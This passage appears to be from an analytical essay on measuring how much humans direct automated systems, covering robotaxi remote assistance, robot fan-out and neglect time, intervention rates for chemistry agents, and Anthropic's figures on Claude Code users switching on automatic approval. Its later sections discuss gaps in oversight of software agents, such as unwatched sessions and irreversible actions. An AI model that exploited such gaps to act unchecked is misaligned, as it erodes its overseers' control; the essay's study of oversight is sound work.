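Tesla is the only one of the seven that acknowledges remote driving. Its operators may advise the car, change its path or send what Tesla's letter calls "discrete vehicle commands", such as a new waypoint or a short nudge forwards or backwards. As a last resort, an operator can take direct control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. (Elsewhere the letter gives a stricter condition, that direct input starts only from a standstill.) At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, much less than at normal traffic speeds, so the limit is a sensible precaution. Tesla has the most reason of the seven to publish its delay, but it gave no figure. Some of its operators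 work in Palo Alto, more than 2,000 kilometres from the cars they support in Austin.

Waymo denies that its staff drive the cars at all (*Advice, not control*, 2026). About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, and about half of its agents are in the Philippines. They respond to requests from the cars and suggest paths around obstacles, which the cars can reject or delay taking. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. This is good evidence that the car keeps checking whether a suggested path is clear, although it is a single example chosen by the company.

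The letter also describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent in the United States move a stopped car off a fast road. The car creeps forwards at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it has left the lane. Waymo had used the tool only in training. As with Tesla's nudge, one brief command fixes the speed and path of a short movement. Whether this counts as driving depends on who watches for a person stepping in front of the car, and it is unclear from either letter whether the car's own obstacle checks remain active. At 2 mph, somebody probably has time to notice, but under J3016 driving does not become assistance because it is slow or rare.

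Outside evidence on these claims is limited. Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025, examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance, and confirmed that it followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Aurora, a member of the consortium, writes that it led the group's effort to define the remote assistant's job. The audit is therefore useful evidence that Waymo follows the industry's distinction between advice and driving, but not that the distinction is correct. *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) has since added guidance on training.

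All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo argued that the number of requests would be misleading because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to the number of answers that changed what a car did, which the senator also asked for and Waymo also withheld. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at passing such obstacles, but not necessarily that they need less help overall.

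The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects most strongly to Waymo's overseas staff holding local driving licences instead of American ones. It also considers the longer delay in their connections a serious risk. The objection about licences seems stronger. An extra tenth of a second matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds, but an agent who has never learned an American traffic rule may give bad advice even without any delay. The senator plans a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for delay and for reporting.

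The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus while its stop sign was out, which is illegal. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. It is less able to check an answer when it requested help because its own sensors and software had not settled the matter. The worker did not steer and was an assistant by J3016's definitions, but a single answer from that person led the car to break the law.

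## Measures that replace the two categories

A count of inputs would rank the remote worker who misled the Waymo car among the people least involved in driving it. Other measures place a person's involvement on a scale, based on how much of her attention the machine requires, how often it has to wait for her, or which parts of the work it leaves to her.

### How long a robot can go without attention

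Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably after the user turns to something else. Their example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is the time until it stops. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time that one intervention takes. The two together give attention demand, the share of a person's time that one robot uses up:

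*D* = *E* / (*E* + *N*),

where *E* is the interaction effort and *N* is the neglect time. Fan-out, the number of such robots that one person can run, is 1/*D*. With 10 seconds of effort and 50 of neglect time, demand is 1/6 and fan-out is 6. While the first robot works alone for 50 seconds, the user can give ten seconds to each of five others. The earlier estimate of six STAR robots per operator was a calculation of this kind. A car has almost no neglect time, so its demand is close to 1 and a person can drive only one.

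Effort is hard to measure because most of it is mental. Before touching the controls, the user has to notice which robot needs help, work out what happened to it and decide what it should do next. If she spends ten seconds of every minute on a robot, seven on this thinking and three on the command, an input log records only the three. Fan-out calculated from the log would be 20 instead of 6.

Effort also grows with the number of robots, because the user takes longer to check them all. If each additional robot adds one second to every intervention, a user with four robots spends 13 seconds on each intervention. Attending to the other three robots then takes 39 of the 50 seconds available. With five robots, each intervention would take 14 seconds and the other four robots would need 56, so she can run at most four.

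Fan-out can rise without any improvement in the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so slowing it down lengthens its neglect time. If halving the speed doubles the neglect time, fan-out in the example rises from 6 to 11, but 11 robots at half speed cover less ground than 6 at full speed.

A robot with a longer neglect time can also demand more of the user's attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself but must be instructed in predicate logic, a formal notation for statements about the world. If such a robot runs alone for 200 seconds and its instructions take 60 seconds to write, its attention demand is 0.23. It runs alone four times as long as the first robot but takes up a larger share of the user's time.

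### Testing fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea on simulated robots that searched a maze for ten hidden targets. People raced each other for prizes in groups of eight, with each person controlling 18 robots. In earlier trials without prizes, some paid subjects had hardly tried. Users directed a robot by dragging a marker to its destination. Simple robots went straight towards the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots could get around small obstacles, and planning robots could sense nearby obstacles and calculate a route past them.

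Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing robots at random and timing them. The measured times were too long to match actual use, because people redirected robots before they got stuck and set short goals for robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command before it stops or receives another. They took the average number of active robots as the fan-out and divided activity time by fan-out to get interaction effort. Since every robot had the same interface, the effort should have been the same for all of them.

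| Robot | Fan-out, dense maze | Effort, dense maze | Fan-out, open maze | Effort, open maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

In each maze the differences in effort were small enough to be due to chance, while fan-out varied by a factor of 3.5 in the dense maze and almost five in the open one. This supports the prediction, but the calculated effort is only the average time between commands. Fan-out, the average number of active robots, equals commands per second multiplied by the average time a robot stays active after each command, so dividing activity time by fan-out gives the time between commands.

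If the times are in seconds, the users gave a command about every three seconds, whether they were keeping one or two simple robots moving or nine planning robots. They would look equally busy in a log of all their inputs. The difference appears only if the log records which robot received each command, because a planning robot in the open maze ran for about 24 seconds per command and a simple one for about five.

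Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. Bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the lowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed. The slow robots had nearly three times the fan-out but covered only about 55 per cent as much ground, calculated by multiplying the number of active robots by their speed. The calculated effort also changed when fan-out fell close to 1 with the fastest simple robots, so the equation probably works worst for machines that need almost constant attention.

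Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, tried to predict how well a team would do from measurements of single robots. Thirteen people supplied the measurements, and 24 others ran teams of three robots that had to collect nine goals. Some robots needed an instruction for every junction, while others explored a region that the user picked. The predicted completion times were close to the real ones in simple mazes, although the agreement was not statistically significant. In the most complex mazes, teams made up mainly of junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted.

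The users reduced their workload by stationing the robots in different areas and ignoring each one until a goal appeared near it. This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formulas assume that each robot has its own job and that the user has to keep all of them working. When the jobs overlap, a fourth robot may still be useful even if the fan-out is three, because it could wait in a part of the maze with no other robots.

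Neglect time also depends on what level of performance the user accepts. In an earlier experiment by Crandall and colleagues, a robot following a list of waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity after 30 seconds without attention. A user who accepts 30 per cent can leave the robot alone for longer than that, while one who requires 50 per cent has to return sooner. The same robot therefore has a different fan-out for each user.

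These measures are useful for staffing decisions but less useful for measuring human direction. The machinist's computer-controlled mill has a long neglect time, but that does not show who chose the shape of the bracket.

### How often the machine has to wait

The simplest intervention rate is the number of inputs per second, but the result depends on how it is calculated. Miller and colleagues, who expected wheelchair users to give fewer commands as the software helped more, averaged the reciprocals of the gaps before each input. If a user gives one input after 0.1 seconds and another after a further 9.9, this method gives about five inputs a second, although the user gave only two in ten seconds. The error hardly matters for a joystick that sends commands steadily, but it would be large for someone who types in bursts.

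A stricter rate counts only the interventions that the machine cannot do without. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose one for software that uses a large language model to design molecules and sometimes to run chemistry experiments. Their rate is

*R* = *G* / *C*,

where *G* is the number of mandatory human gates and *C* is the number of consequential decisions in the work. A gate is an intervention without which the ordinary work cannot continue. AutoLabs, for example, writes laboratory procedures that a person has to verify before the equipment carries them out, and that verification is a gate. Monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints are not gates, provided that the software can otherwise proceed.

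Li and colleagues give examples of consequential decisions, such as the choice of a molecule, a plan, a tool or a moment to stop, but they give no rule for counting them. If an agent replaces six parts of a molecule, chooses a way to make the result and then waits for a chemist to approve it, there is one gate, but the six replacements could count as one decision or as six.

| What counts as a decision | Decisions | Intervention rate |
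|---|---|---|
| The final molecule and the method | 2 | 50% |
| Each replaced part and the method | 7 | 14% |
| Each edit to the molecule's written form and the method | 43 | 2% |

The last row arises because such software often writes a molecule as a string of characters. According to Li and colleagues, replacing one part of a molecule can take five to eight edits when the software changes one character at a time, but a single edit in a notation built from larger units. The table assumes seven edits. The chemist does the same thing in every row, so the rate changes only with the size of the agent's steps. To compare two agents, researchers would need to list what counts as a decision before running either one.

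A careless approval also raises the rate as much as a careful one, because the rate measures how much a system depends on permission. The operator in the American delegation's example, who approves every strike by reflex, would score 100 per cent if each strike counted as one decision. A chemist who watches an agent all afternoon and stops it twice would score zero, because the agent did not need her permission to continue.

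An agent can have a low intervention rate and still be incompetent. One that never needs permission but fails nine times out of ten has an intervention rate of zero. The completion rate, which Li and colleagues also propose, helps because it measures the share of attempts in which the agent completes a given feedback loop without a gate. For this agent it would be 10 per cent.

### Profiles by function

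The model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 has separate ratings for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each rating can fall anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. A machine therefore gets four ratings instead of the single rank it would get on the ten-level scale. The IEC scheme for surgical robots works in much the same way.

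Firlej and Taeihagh describe two weapons that show why the separate ratings matter. They divide a weapon's work into moving, navigating, choosing targets and triggering. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and some also navigate, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds its own targets with motion detectors but performs none of the other functions by itself. Scoring one point for each autonomous function gives the munition two or three points and the sentry gun one. The munition therefore ranks as more autonomous, although most people who worry about autonomous weapons would worry more about automating the choice of targets.

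Keeping the profile instead of the total avoids that mistake but doesn't give a clear ranking. With ten grades for each of four functions, there are 10,000 possible profiles, and one profile is clearly more automated than another only if it is at least as high on every function. In about four out of five pairs, each profile is higher than the other on at least one function. A regulator who needs to rank all machines in a single order would have to decide which functions matter most.

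A profile can also overstate how much a person directs the system, because the functions depend on each other. Suppose software screens 200 radar contacts and displays three, and the operator picks one. The profile records a human decision, but she could not have picked any of the 197 contacts she never saw.

### Software agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. People usually direct agents by typing. As with spoken commands to a surgical robot, the form of a message does not show how much work it covers.

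Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, cites a scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) that sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. The roles run from operator, who directs the agent's work, to observer, who only monitors it. With a coding agent, each role might produce a message like these:

| User's role | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Operator | "Change the timeout on line 40 to 30 seconds" |
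| Collaborator | "I've rewritten the login form, so you write the tests" |
| Consultant | "Keep the old date format", after the agent has asked |
| Approver | "Yes", when the agent asks to publish the new version |
| Observer | "Stop", or nothing at all |

Neither the number nor the length of the messages ranks these users by how much they direct the system. The approver's one-word message determines whether every customer receives the new version, while the operator's longer message changes a single number. The five roles do rank the users, but they describe how the work is arranged, which may differ from what people actually do. An approver who stops reading the requests still holds the role but no longer evaluates what they approve, and one person can move through all five roles in an afternoon.

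A profile shows more precisely what changing a setting does. By default, the user of Claude Code approves each action. The agent reads the files, works out what is wrong and makes the edits, and the user can veto each step. If she switches on automatic approval, she loses that veto, but the other three functions do not change.

The closest measure to neglect time is turn length, the time from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks.

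Turn length has the same weakness as the neglect time of a slow robot, because it depends on how fast the system works. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If producing output took up the whole turn, fast mode would shorten a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes, and the agent would seem much less autonomous even though the user had directed it no more closely.

### Did fewer approvals mean less supervision?

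Users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the system, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

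The two figures support this less well than they seem to, though it is plausible. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she switches to automatic approval, she has to interrupt to object. For example, in 100 turns a newcomer might refuse 20 actions and interrupt 5 times, while an experienced user might interrupt 9 times and have nothing to refuse. Interruptions would almost double, but total corrections would fall from 25 to 9. Anthropic's post gives no figure for refusals, so readers can't tell from it whether total corrections rose or fell.

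Experienced users' higher interruption rate may not come from the sessions with automatic approval. If they interrupted 5 per cent of turns in those sessions and just under 12 per cent in the others, the average would still be about 9 per cent. In that case, people who had switched off approvals would interrupt no more often than beginners.

Not every interruption is a check on the agent. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is supervision. Another 17 per cent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 5 per cent from users who had changed what they wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

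Among outside customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Some decline is to be expected, since a long task contains more steps than anyone could approve one by one, but it still suggests that people check a smaller share of agents' actions as the work becomes more complex.

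Approvals may always have been a poor form of supervision. A beginner who approves forty requests in an hour probably does not read them all. Programmers can also test the finished code and undo it if it fails, and neither check is recorded as an approval or an interruption. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Even with automatic approval on, such a question can require a human answer before work continues.

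Fewer approvals therefore meant less checking of individual steps in advance. Whether they meant less supervision overall is still open, and probably differs between users who watch the agent work and users who leave it unattended. This matters because Anthropic uses the finding to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic may well be right that such rules would add friction without much safety, but it sells the agent, and its figures do not show how many errors either kind of user caught.

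### A short reporting format

Li and colleagues recommend that developers record an agent's permitted tools, its approval gates, the conditions for stopping it, and a trace of inputs, outputs and human overrides. A shorter record is enough to describe how a person directed one piece of work. It must include when she gave inputs, what she commanded, which control loops the machine closed and what power she had to intervene.

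In the example below, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login page, with automatic approval switched on. The job takes 22 minutes.

| Entry | Record for this job |
|---|---|
| Input timing | Request (two minutes to write), an answer to the agent's question at minute 8, an interruption at minute 13 (one minute each). She watched in between and left at minute 14. |
| Command content | A goal (the page should accept long passwords), a limit (leave the database alone) and one correction (keep the old error message). |
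| Loops closed by the machine | It edited the code, ran the tests and revised the code until they passed. It chose which files to change. Nothing checked whether the tests covered the right cases. |
| Power to intervene | She could stop the agent at any time and undo its edits, but not recall emails. Nobody was watching for the last eight minutes. |

The earlier measures can be calculated from this record, but their values depend on what one counts. The developer spent four of the 22 minutes giving input, which gives an attention demand of 0.18 and a fan-out of 5.5. If the time she spent watching is included, she was occupied for 14 minutes and fan-out drops to 1.6. If the agent could not have continued without an answer to its question, there was one mandatory gate. The intervention rate would exclude her interruption because it was voluntary, even though it changed the result.

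The entry on loops is easier to fill in for a software agent than for a surgical robot or a car, because the agent acts through its tools and a log of its tool calls records what it did between messages. The log does not record why the agent stopped revising, so someone still has to check whether the tests were a sensible target.

The last entry should list irreversible actions separately, because a stop button cannot undo an email that has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its outside customers' agents took were irreversible, or about 8,000 in its sample of almost a million.
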